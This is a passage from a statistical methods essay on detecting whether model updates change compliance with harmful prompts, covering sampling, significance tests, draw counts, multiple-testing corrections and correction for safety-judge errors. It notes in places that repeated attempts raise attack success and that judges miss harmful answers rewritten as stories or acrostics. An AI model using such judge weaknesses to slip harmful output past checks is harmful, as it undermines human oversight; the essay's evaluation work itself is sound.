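These rates are much lower than Larsen's 5% to 12% at temperature zero. The studies used different models and prompts, and Larsen had five chances to catch a disagreement, more than Kadadekar's comparisons had. Larsen's partial-answer label also adds a boundary that responses can cross. Still, Kadadekar's hand check suggests that a good share of greedy flips come from labeling, though the check relied on a single reviewer and none of the three models had more than 3 billion parameters.

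### Fixing the numbers

Testers who run their own models can remove most numerical variation. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had flipped before. The ordinary version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, reproduced 22 label changes. With vLLM's batch-invariant kernels turned on, no labels changed and the responses were identical character for character.

The fix slows generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved fixed-order kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes this as a 61.5% loss of throughput, but 61.5% is the increase in running time, and throughput fell by 38%. The paper also reports that the developers of SGLang, another such program, reduced the overhead to about 34%.

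*LLM-42* (2026) describes generating tokens with the fast kernels, checking them against a repeatable calculation and going back if they disagree. Using 32-bit numbers also works, but takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train near ties out of the model, which reduced token flips by 35%. That may help a developer, but not someone who needs to test a given checkpoint, because the training creates a new one.

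Setting a random seed does not stop the answers from varying. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random choice of tokens, but numerical differences change the probabilities behind that choice. People testing a hosted model usually can't control the kernels or the other requests in the batch, so they can only repeat the test and see how much the answers vary.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that numerical variation may also matter at ordinary temperatures, because it slightly shifts token probabilities. In the small Qwen model with bfloat16, changing the batch size typically shifted the gap between the top two scores by about 0.08. If a prompt's outcome depended on one choice between two equally likely tokens, a shift of that size would move the compliance rate from 50% to about 52%. A tester would not notice this with 100 draws. More draws reduce the statistical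 error but not the effect of different conditions. With 10,000 draws per version, the smallest reliable change at that rate is 1.4 points, so a tester who sampled the old model on a quiet server and the new one on a busy server could find a "reliable" change even if the two models were identical.

Repeatable answers help with finding bugs and checking someone else's results, but they do not solve the greedy decoding problem, because they again make the error exactly zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general. For safety testing, it is enough to make the narrower objection that one repeatable answer reveals almost nothing about the other answers users may get at the temperatures they use.

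### The worst of many answers

A clinician usually wants to know how a patient is doing in general. Safety testers often care more about the worst thing a model will produce, and a typical response is poor evidence of that. The chance of at least one compliant answer in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model complies with a harmful prompt 5% of the time, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If it complies 0.1% of the time, a single try will almost certainly be refused, but 1,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

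An update can therefore make a rare failure far more common without visibly changing the results of a normal test. Suppose it raises the compliance rate from 0.01% to 0.1%. A tester who takes 100 draws from each version will see only refusals about 90% of the time. But if 10,000 people send the prompt, the expected number of harmful answers rises from one to ten.

Larsen estimated how many tries an attacker would need for the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced any compliance, about 13% of all combinations. The median was two, which means that half of these combinations complied in at least half of their responses, so the models did not normally refuse those prompts. The estimate leaves out most prompts with very low compliance rates, where repeated tries make the biggest difference, because a prompt with a 1% compliance rate will usually produce no compliance in 20 responses.

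Compliant answers also differ in how bad they are. Fraser and colleagues scored answers to hate speech requests with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. For one fine-tuned Mistral model, the answers that were not refusals averaged only around 0.3, but some were highly toxic, which a reader could not have learned from the average or from one typical answer.

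### Where models are easier to measure than patients

Separate conversations share no memory, so the tester does not need to correct for practice effects. This holds only if the tester turns off any feature that carries information between conversations, and it does not apply to prompts the model saw during training.

If the new version's answers look suspicious, testers can also take another thousand draws from the old checkpoint, provided they still have it. A clinician who wants a more precise first measurement cannot retest the patient as they were before therapy.

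For short answers, sampling may be unnecessary. The software calculates a probability for every possible next token, so if a prompt demands a one-word answer, the tester can read off the probability of "yes". Different spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes", have separate probabilities, which the tester adds together. For an answer of several tokens, the tester multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the first token has a probability of 0.6 and the second has a probability of 0.9 after it, the two-token answer has a probability of 0.54. From the full set of token scores, the tester can also calculate the probabilities at any other temperature.

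Exact probabilities solve the worst problem with greedy answers, because they show how much the model's token probabilities have changed even if the most probable token stays the same. They have no sampling error, though numerical variation still affects the last digits.

The method is of limited use for harmful requests, because a model can comply in too many ways for anyone to add up the probabilities of all the responses that would count. The probability of a refusing first token is an unreliable substitute, since "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that", and a model may refuse in its first sentence and then comply in its third. Testers would have to check the substitute against complete responses to the prompt in question.

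When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of "yes" depends on that reasoning. A tester can sample 20 pieces of reasoning, read the probability of "yes" after each one and average the results. This removes the randomness of the final token, but the average still depends on which reasoning was sampled. Some companies withhold token probabilities or reveal only the highest few, so the tester may have to count sampled answers instead.

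## Testing for a changed rate on one prompt and on many

Counting sampled answers works for nearly any model and any harmful request. To compare two versions on one prompt, a tester fixes the settings, samples the same number of responses from each version, and has a judge label them. The tester then tests whether the compliance rates differ and reports an interval for the difference.

### A procedure for one prompt

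The settings include the temperature, the length limit and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). A system prompt can change without anyone editing it, because some applications insert today's date into it. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, moving the date forward by one day changed the text of the final answer on a median of 62% of items. For four of the six models, a one-day change switched as many answers between right and wrong as a larger change in the date did. A tester who samples the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday should therefore use the same date in both system prompts.

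Testers can't control some settings. The commercial GPT models that Xu and Wu compared do not accept a temperature setting, so they could only hold everything else constant. They also finished sampling each model before starting on the next, over two weeks in July and August 2026. If the company's servers changed during that time, the effect would look like a difference between versions. Alternating between the versions avoids this problem.

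The judge should see the responses in random order, with no sign of which version produced them. Otherwise, a judge who expects the new version to be worse may judge its borderline answers more harshly.

Suppose the old version complies in 1 of 20 sampled responses and the new version in 6 of 20. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 7 compliant responses out of 40 as fixed. If the two versions have the same compliance rate, those 7 are equally likely to be any 7 of the 40. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose 7 responses from 40, and 852,720 of them (4.6%) include at most one from the old version. A split at least this lopsided in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.09. By the usual 5% standard, the tester has not shown that the rate changed.

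If the tester takes 100 draws per version and sees the same rates, 5 of 100 and 30 of 100, the p-value falls to about 0.0000035, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

A p-value does not show how large the change is, so the tester also needs a confidence interval. Newcombe's method, a common choice for two proportions, gives a 95% interval for the increase of 1 to 47 percentage points with 20 draws and 15 to 35 points with 100.

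The first of these intervals just excludes zero, although Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.09. The two methods disagree because Fisher's test is conservative with small counts. If both versions comply 10% of the time and the tester takes 20 draws from each, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 in only about 1.2% of comparisons, not 5%. A borderline result can therefore depend on the method, so the tester should choose one before seeing the data.

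### How many draws to take

With three draws per version, even a complete reversal from three refusals to three compliant answers has a p-value of 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to choose 3 responses from 6 put all the compliant responses in one version. The smallest possible p-value falls to 0.03 with four draws per version and to 0.008 with five.

The advice that three draws are enough comes from work on problems other than detecting a changed rate. Larsen wanted to find each prompt's most common label, which three responses identify about 95% of the time, and Cacioli wanted to rank questions by how often a model gets them right. A prompt whose compliance rate rises from 5% to 30% keeps the same most common label, so a tester who follows Larsen's advice could miss the change.

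The number of draws needed depends on the size of the change and on the power, which is the probability of detecting a change of that size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard formula is

draws per version = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 140 draws per version. Fisher's test needs somewhat more draws because it is conservative.

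| Compliance rate before | Compliance rate after | Draws per version, standard formula | Draws per version, Fisher's test (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 32 | 43 |
| 5% | 15% | 137 | 160 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 470 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,315 | 2,500 |

The 20 draws in the first example were too few to reliably detect even a very large change. If the true rates are 5% and 30%, Fisher's test on 20 draws per version gives a p-value below 0.05 only about 45% of the time.

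*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does the same calculation for whole benchmarks, counting prompts instead of draws. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 23% chance of detecting it, and HarmBench, with 400, has a 19% chance.

Testers need fewer new draws if they reuse old ones. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied whether an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improves when it trains on its own answers. They re-evaluated the untrained model at the start of each experiment and combined eleven of these evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 draws per problem. With a baseline that large, about 60 draws from the new version would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 15%. This works only if the settings have not changed since the old draws were taken, which is easier to ensure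 for a downloaded checkpoint than for a hosted model.

### When every draw is a refusal

Safety testers often see no compliant responses at all. The largest compliance rate that is still reasonably consistent with K refusals in a row is the rate at which such a run has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᴷ = 0.05

For 20 draws, p is 13.9%, so a model that refused every time might still comply with nearly one request in seven. For larger numbers of draws, the bound is close to 3 divided by K, or about 3% for 100 draws and 0.1% for 3,000.

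Xu and colleagues apply this bound to math problems that their model failed 128 times in a row. The success rate on such a problem could still be as high as 2.3%, so they call the problem "unreached" with that many tries rather than unsolvable.

They also tested a popular rule that counts a problem as newly solvable if the model failed every time before training and succeeded at least once afterward. When they applied the rule to two evaluations of a model with no training in between, it counted 7 of 25 problems as newly solvable, each because of a single success in 128 tries. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, 5.8% of the unreached problems still met the stricter requirement.

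A safety tester would make the same mistake by flagging every prompt that the old version always refused and the new version answered once. One harmful answer may be reason enough to act, but it is weak evidence that the update caused it, because the old version might have given the same answer if sampled once more. In the same research, a test of refusals that was too small made self-training appear to lower the refusal rate by 10 points. Xu and colleagues list this among their false findings and put the cost of avoiding it at $2.

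Setting an upper limit on one model's rate can take far fewer draws than detecting a difference between two models. If a model refused all 520 AdvBench prompts, with one draw per prompt, its average harm rate on similar prompts would probably be below 0.6%, even though 520 prompts are too few to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. The limit applies only to the average, because a model that would answer one of the prompts half the time could still easily refuse all 520.

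### From one prompt to a thousand

If an update changes nothing and a tester runs a separate test at the 5% level on each of 1,000 prompts, the tester can expect up to 50 false alarms. Fisher's test usually produces fewer. With 20 draws per version and a compliance rate of 10% on every prompt, it would produce about 12. Prompts that both versions always refuse produce none.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This reduces statistical power only slightly when there are few prompts and many draws. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) compares Claude, GPT and Grok models on three fixed scenarios involving vulnerable people, with 100 responses per model to each scenario. There are nine comparisons, so the threshold is 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. On one scenario, the GPT and Grok models differed with a p-value of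 0.0000006, far below that threshold.

With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is 0.00005. With ten draws per version, only a complete reversal passes. A change from 0 of 10 compliant responses to 10 of 10 has a p-value of 0.00001, but a change from 0 to 9 has a p-value of 0.0001 and fails. With 100 draws per version, a rise from 0 to 15 compliant responses is enough.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, allowing some false alarms but limiting their expected share of all flags, called the false discovery rate, to a chosen level such as 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/1,000, the next with 0.05 × 2/1,000, and so on. The tester then finds the last p-value that falls below its limit and flags that prompt and all those before it. If the last to pass is the 40th, with a p-value of 0.0018 against a limit of 0.002, the tester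 flags 40 prompts and should expect at most about two false alarms.

Xu and colleagues used this procedure with a one-sided Fisher test on each problem. To check it, they ran it on evaluations of the untrained model that they had left out of the baseline, and it flagged nothing.

The procedure has a drawback for safety testing, because whether it flags a prompt depends on the other prompts in the set. With ten draws per version and 1,000 prompts, it flags a rise from 0 of 10 to 8 of 10 only if at least 15 prompts show changes that strong. Whether it flags a request for nerve agent instructions could therefore depend on how many requests for song lyrics the tester included. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that resell access to commercial models, reanalyzed one round of results using only the 35 pairs of service and model that it had measured twice, and one pair lost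 its flag although its own data had not changed. It seems better to list the few most dangerous prompts in advance and apply the correction to them separately.

Running many tests also limits what a study can detect. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small Qwen models to judge whether they could solve a problem, then checked whether the training had changed which problems they could solve. It took 32 answers per problem from each version and made 4,848 comparisons. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 32 comparisons showed a change, all on coding problems.

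The effective threshold was about 0.00033. If the old version never solved a problem, the new version had to solve it in at least 12 of 32 tries to meet that threshold. A rise from 0% to 30%, which would be a serious problem for a harmful prompt, could easily have gone unnoticed. The paper warns that a failed test does not prove that two rates are equal.

The same study compared overall churn with noise. It labeled a problem as solvable if at least one of five answers was correct, and 4.5% of these labels changed after training. Based on the 32 answers per problem, two sets of five answers from the unchanged model would be expected to disagree on 5.4% of labels. In each of the two coding comparisons for the larger model, 11 problems passed Fisher's test for a changed rate even though churn was below the noise level. A normal amount of churn therefore does not guarantee that behavior on every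 prompt stayed the same.

With too few draws, the correction can make it nearly impossible to find anything. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play simple video games, ran 697 Fisher tests with five runs per model in each setting. None was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A perfect split, with five wins against none, has a p-value of 0.008, so the procedure could flag a difference only if at least 111 of the comparisons were perfect splits. The paper acknowledges this lack of power, yet from a similar set of 55 tests, which also found nothing, it suggests that the models' weakness is spatial reasoning and not memory. Tests this weak can't support that conclusion.

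Testing only whether a model got worse overall avoids most of these corrections. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain, counting only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The test can detect a 0.3% drop in accuracy, but like an average, it misses gains and losses that cancel out.

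### Borrowing information from other prompts

Fisher's test uses only the draws from the prompt being tested, whereas a hierarchical model also uses draws from the other prompts. The usual choice for yes-or-no results is the beta-binomial model, which Cacioli suggested as a way to avoid treating all questions as equally noisy. It assumes that the prompts' compliance rates follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and that each prompt's draws are independent given its rate.

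*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the beta distribution by its average μ and a number ν that is larger when the rates are more alike. If x of K draws comply, the estimated rate for the prompt is

(x + νμ) / (K + ν)

This is the rate the tester would get by adding ν imaginary draws that comply at the group's average rate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the method as partial pooling, a compromise between treating all prompts as one and treating them as unrelated. The tester estimates μ and ν from the data.

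Suppose the average compliance rate is 2% and ν is 50. If the model complies with a prompt in 2 of 10 draws, the estimated rate for that prompt is (2 + 1)/(10 + 50), or 5%. The estimate allows for regression to the mean, which is sensible for most such prompts because a prompt with a low rate can reach 2 of 10 by luck.

But suppose this prompt's compliance rate really is 20%. The pooled model would assign a probability of only about 0.02% to a rate that high. With 20 compliant responses in 100 draws, the estimate would still be only 14%, and it would take about 1,000 draws to reach 19%. Pooling lowers the average error across all prompts but raises it for unusual ones, which may be the ones a safety tester is looking for. Pooled estimates seem useful for summarizing a large set, but a dangerous prompt should be judged by its own draws.

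The same choice affects comparisons between versions. If the old version complies in 1 of 20 responses and the new one in 6 of 20, the beta distribution above shrinks the estimated increase from 25 points to 7. If the tester instead treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the new version has the higher rate is 98%. Like the similar probability for the PHQ-9, this figure leaves out the possibility that nothing changed, so it shouldn't be read as far stronger evidence than the p-value of 0.09.

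### Retesting flagged prompts

When one prompt stands out among 1,000, part of its result is probably due to luck. The simplest safeguard is to sample that prompt again and judge it on the new samples alone. Combining them with the old samples would include the lucky results again.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 prompts have a compliance rate of 5% under both versions, while 10 rise from 5% to 30%. The tester takes 20 draws per version on each prompt and keeps the prompts on which the new version complied at least three more times than the old one. About 33 unchanged prompts and 9 changed ones would pass this screen. The tester then takes 100 fresh draws per version on each of these 42 prompts and applies Fisher's test with a Bonferroni correction for 42 tests. This would confirm about 8 of the 10 real changes, with less than a 5% chance of any false alarm.

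The two stages take about 48,000 draws, while giving every prompt 100 draws per version would take 200,000. If the 48,000 draws were spread evenly, each version would get 24 draws per prompt, and after correcting for 1,000 tests the tester would find almost none of the changes. The screen misses some smaller changes, and a prompt whose rate rose from 5% to 15% would pass it only about 38% of the time.

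Screening with single draws requires less sampling but works much worse. In the data from Xu and Wu, single draws missed more than half of the reliable changes, and only about half of the 396 flips they showed matched a reliable change.

Flags based on fairly large samples can also fail to repeat. When *What the Middleman Delivers* measured its 35 service-model pairs a second time, six gained or lost a flag under the same test. Some of these services may have changed between rounds. For a hosted model, the tester should therefore take fresh draws from both versions at the same time rather than compare the new one with old records.

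### Checking results as they come in

Testers often check the results early and stop if they seem clear. With a standard test, this raises the false alarm rate, because each check is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. On large samples, checking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gives a false alarm rate of about 14%.

Some newer methods let testers look at the data any number of times. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains these methods in terms of betting. A gambler bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's winnings are called an e-value, and large winnings are evidence of a change.

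For one prompt, the tester could sample responses in pairs, one from each version, and ignore pairs in which both comply or neither does. If the compliance rates are equal, the one compliant response in each remaining pair is equally likely to come from either version, like a coin toss. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and always bets half the money that the new version is the one that complied. The money grows by half if the bet wins and falls by half if it loses. If the rates are equal, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the gambler plays. The tester can check after every pair, stop and report a change if the money reaches $20, and keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

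Eight wins in a row turn $1 into $25.63. Reaching $20 takes about 35 pairs on average if the true rates are 5% and 30%, and about 110 if they are 5% and 15%. These numbers are close to the fixed sample sizes in the table, but the tester doesn't have to guess the size of the change beforehand. If the rate has not changed, the game may go on forever, so the tester still needs a limit on the number of draws. This version detects only increases, but a tester can also detect decreases by splitting the starting money between two gamblers who bet in opposite directions.

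Confidence sequences similarly give intervals that stay valid at every sample size. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends e-values to audits in which testers choose each new prompt based on earlier answers, as people do when they search for a model's weaknesses. Ordinary tests assume that the tester planned the sampling in advance, so they don't fit this kind of search.

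Stopping when the results seem to have settled is riskier. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates stabilize after about 20 to 50 draws per prompt and suggests stopping then. *Knowing When to Stop* describes rules that end sampling early for items on which the model behaves consistently. Both approaches save money, but a model can refuse consistently over a long run and still pose a real risk. A model that complies with a prompt 2% of the time has a 36% chance of refusing it 50 times in a row.

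### Where to spend the draws

Some prompts need fewer draws than others. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses the next prompt after every response. It keeps a beta distribution for each prompt's rate and calculates the probability that the rate is above some threshold, such as a 95% chance of the desired behavior. It then samples the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold, so prompts with rates clearly above or below it get few further draws.

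On two tests of AI agents, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than equal sampling, and on a comparison of two chatbots it needed less than half as many. But it had little advantage on 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. In safety testing, prompts normally look alike after a few refusals each, which leaves the method little basis for choosing between them.

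Another approach is to predict which prompts an update will break. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on updates to open-weight models. One was the new model's confidence in its own answer. Others compared the two versions, for example by how much probability each assigned to the same text. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than an answer that stayed correct, so guessing would score 0.5.

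No sign worked best on every test. On MMLU-Pro, which is multiple-choice, the new model's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85. The old model's low confidence identified flips fairly well there, scoring 0.74 to 0.84, but was often no better than guessing on one of the programming tests. Comparisons between versions added useful information more often on harder math and programming, where combining several of them rarely beat the best one.

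These scores cover only questions that the old model answered correctly, so they require an answer key. When Sheng and Lu included all the MMLU-Pro questions, the score for new-model confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that neither version can answer. This problem should matter less for harmful prompts, since the old version refuses most of them and the tester can easily set aside the others.

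Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three examples, the 10% chosen using the better of the two signs they compared included 29% to 40% of the negative flips, against about 10% for a random choice. Overall accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three, because the old model also got some of those requests wrong. A tester who used the same 10% to decide where to take extra draws would not have that problem, since sampling a prompt again does not harm users.

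But Sheng and Lu defined flips by greedy decoding, so their warning signs may partly identify near ties. They also did not test refusals. Until someone does, it seems safest to give extra draws first to the prompts where a harmful answer would do the most damage, then to those with a warning sign. Some draws should also go to randomly chosen prompts, because otherwise the tester would never find out which changes the warning signs miss.

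## How judges, paraphrases and whole responses affect the verdict

Sampling more responses reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the judge's labeling mistakes. A significant difference shows that the judge labeled the two versions' responses differently, even though their actual compliance rates may be the same.

### When the judge's errors change

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly compliant responses that it labels as compliance. Its false-positive rate is the share of all other responses that it also labels as compliance. If the true compliance rate is p, the tester will on average observe

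observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Suppose the old version complies with a prompt 40% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The observed rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, close to the true rate. The new version also complies 40% of the time, but it adds caveats to its harmful answers, such as a warning that the activity is illegal. The judge mistakes more of these answers for refusals, so its sensitivity falls to 0.7 and the observed rate drops to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31.

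The tester sees an 8-point improvement, although users get harmful answers exactly as often as before. With 1,000 draws per version, Fisher's test would typically give a p-value of about 0.0002. More draws would only increase the tester's confidence in this false result.

This can't happen if the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate (0.85 using the old version's error rates), so real changes look somewhat smaller and equal rates look equal. False positives can still make a change in rare behavior harder to detect. If the compliance rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the observed rate rises only from 5.9% to 6.7%. Detecting that takes about 12,800 draws per version, compared with 2,300 with a perfect judge.

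A response's style can change a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in other styles while keeping their meaning. People who labeled the rewritten responses agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. But when the responses were rewritten to read like stories, the judge released with the HarmBench test set missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones, up from 6. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 2 to 1. Rewriting the responses as bullet points made little difference to any of the judges.

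### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. In the example, (0.39 − 0.05) / 0.85 and (0.31 − 0.05) / 0.65 both give 0.4, so the false improvement disappears. But if the tester measured the judge's sensitivity only on the old version and used it for both, the new version's corrected rate would be 0.31, and the false improvement would grow from 8 points to 9.

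To measure the error rates, the tester has people label a sample of responses that the judge has also labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample. Suppose people label 100 compliant and 100 other responses from each version in the example. By the interval's variance formula, the corrected difference has a margin of error of about 10 points with 1,000 draws per version, and 8 points even with unlimited draws.

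When compliance is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so most of the human labels should go to noncompliant responses. At a compliance rate of 5%, with the old version's error rates, the best split is about 14 noncompliant responses for every compliant one. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

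Calibrating the judge once and reusing the result for every model would save a lot of labeling. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. When they depend on something else as well, the correction can make a comparison between models worse, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and larger models judged the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the answer key, but 12.7 points less accurate according to one judge's raw labels. After both models' scores were corrected with the same error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

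The correction made things worse because that judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity minus the false-positive rate is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. This difference was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by it, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the models. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide.

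A method called PPI++ did better in these tests. People label some of a version's own responses, and the tester adjusts their result using the judge's labels:

estimate = human rate on labeled responses + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on labeled responses)

If the judge is poor, the weight λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the caveat example, suppose people find compliance in 38 of 100 responses from the new version, and the judge flagged 28 of those 100 and 31% of all 1,000. The best weight is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 0.38 + 0.73 × (0.31 − 0.28), or about 40%. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler advises researchers to publish the judge's error rates for each model, and to make weaker claims if the judge is poor or its error rates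 differ between models.

No correction can help if the judge flags no cases, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Missed cases also make a long run of refusals less reassuring. If 100 draws are all labeled as refusals, the upper limit on the compliance rate is normally about 3%, but it rises to about 15% if the judge catches only one compliant response in five. If nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, the refusals set no upper limit on the compliance rate.

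For a single dangerous prompt, the simplest solution is often to have people read every response. That would be impractical for a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, but sampling 100 responses from each of the two versions gives people only 200 to read.

### How accurate safety judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four models to harmful requests, some plain and some including text designed to get past the model's safeguards. In a subset balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. A tester who used this judge to compare those two models would get less accurate verdicts for Llama.

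These figures understate how accurate the judges would be in ordinary use, because people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to label. The labelers considered only 22% of the flagged responses harmful. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. High agreement between judges, like that reported by Larsen and by Cao and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct.

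Judges also differ in the kind of mistake they make. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, one of them by about 20 to 1 under one set of instructions. Another judge did the reverse. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on 35,508 responses to Chinese safety questions and found no single best one. When the request was for an acrostic, a text with a message hidden in the first characters of its lines, the judges caught between 0.7% and 14% of the unsafe responses.

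A judge's accuracy also depends on the topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognizing explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A published accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide to how well the judge performs on the prompt being tested.

### When patients change their own standards

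Patients' questionnaires have a similar problem, called response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as occurring whenever a change in the condition being measured does not fully explain the observed change. For example, someone rates their chronic back pain as 5 out of 10, with 10 being the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic, which is far more painful, they rate the same back pain as 3. Patients may also change their minds about which parts of life matter most, or about what a term like "mental health" includes.

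Researchers sometimes check for response shift by asking patients, after treatment, to rate again how they felt before it. In an example from *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology*, a man rated his pain as 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterward. He later decided that the 8 should have been a 6, which reduces his improvement from 3 points to 1. But people who expect treatment to help may remember their earlier condition as worse than it was.

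Testers of language models can keep the old responses instead of relying on memory. If the judge has been updated or the human labelers have become stricter, the tester can have the current judge or labelers relabel the responses from both versions. This corrects for a change in the judging standard, but not for the problem in the caveat example, which also fits Vanier and colleagues' definition. In that example, the judge stayed the same and the responses changed, so the tester needs human labels for responses from both versions to detect the problem.

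### A change on the prompt or on the request

Clinical questionnaires usually include several questions about the same condition, so an odd reaction to one question has little effect on the total score. A single prompt is like a questionnaire with only one question. The model may be reacting to what the user wants or to something about the exact wording.

Suppose an update raises the compliance rate on the original wording from 5% to 30% but leaves it at 5% on 19 paraphrases. The change is 25 points on the original wording but averages 1.25 points over all 20 wordings. More draws on the original prompt would just confirm the 25 points. Such a gap between the original and its paraphrases is especially likely if the tester picked the prompt from a large set because it changed so much. Fresh draws remove the effect of lucky sampling, but the tester may still have picked an unusual wording.

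Models often treat similar wordings differently. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) paraphrased harmless prompts that resemble risky ones, and found models that accepted one wording but refused a close paraphrase. They used greedy decoding, so some of these contradictions may reflect only tiny differences in probability.

Training can also tie refusals to particular words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmless phrases from the harmful requests used in safety training and tested how often the trained models refused them. The less a reworded phrase resembled the training requests, the less often the models refused it. So if a developer trains a model on the prompts in a public test set, compliance may fall more on those exact prompts than on rewordings of them.

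Before seeing the new version's responses, the tester should write down what the request is for, including any stated purpose, and then collect paraphrases. Anonto and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each prompt by changing words, changing the formality, making keywords softer or harsher, and rewriting whole sentences. They kept a paraphrase only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.60, on a measure where 1 means the same meaning. To avoid trivial edits, they also excluded any paraphrase that shared more than 90% of its characters with the original.

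Automatic checks like these can let through a different request. "How do I poison the rats in my barn?" might well pass as a paraphrase of the same question about dogs. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) used 15 paraphrases per set and combined automatic checks with manual review. For harmful requests, a person should confirm that the same answer would satisfy every wording. Tricks such as asking the model to play a villain belong in a separate test, because they are attempts to get around a refusal.

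The tester then sends the same wordings to both versions. With M wordings and K draws per wording from each version, the standard error of the average change is roughly

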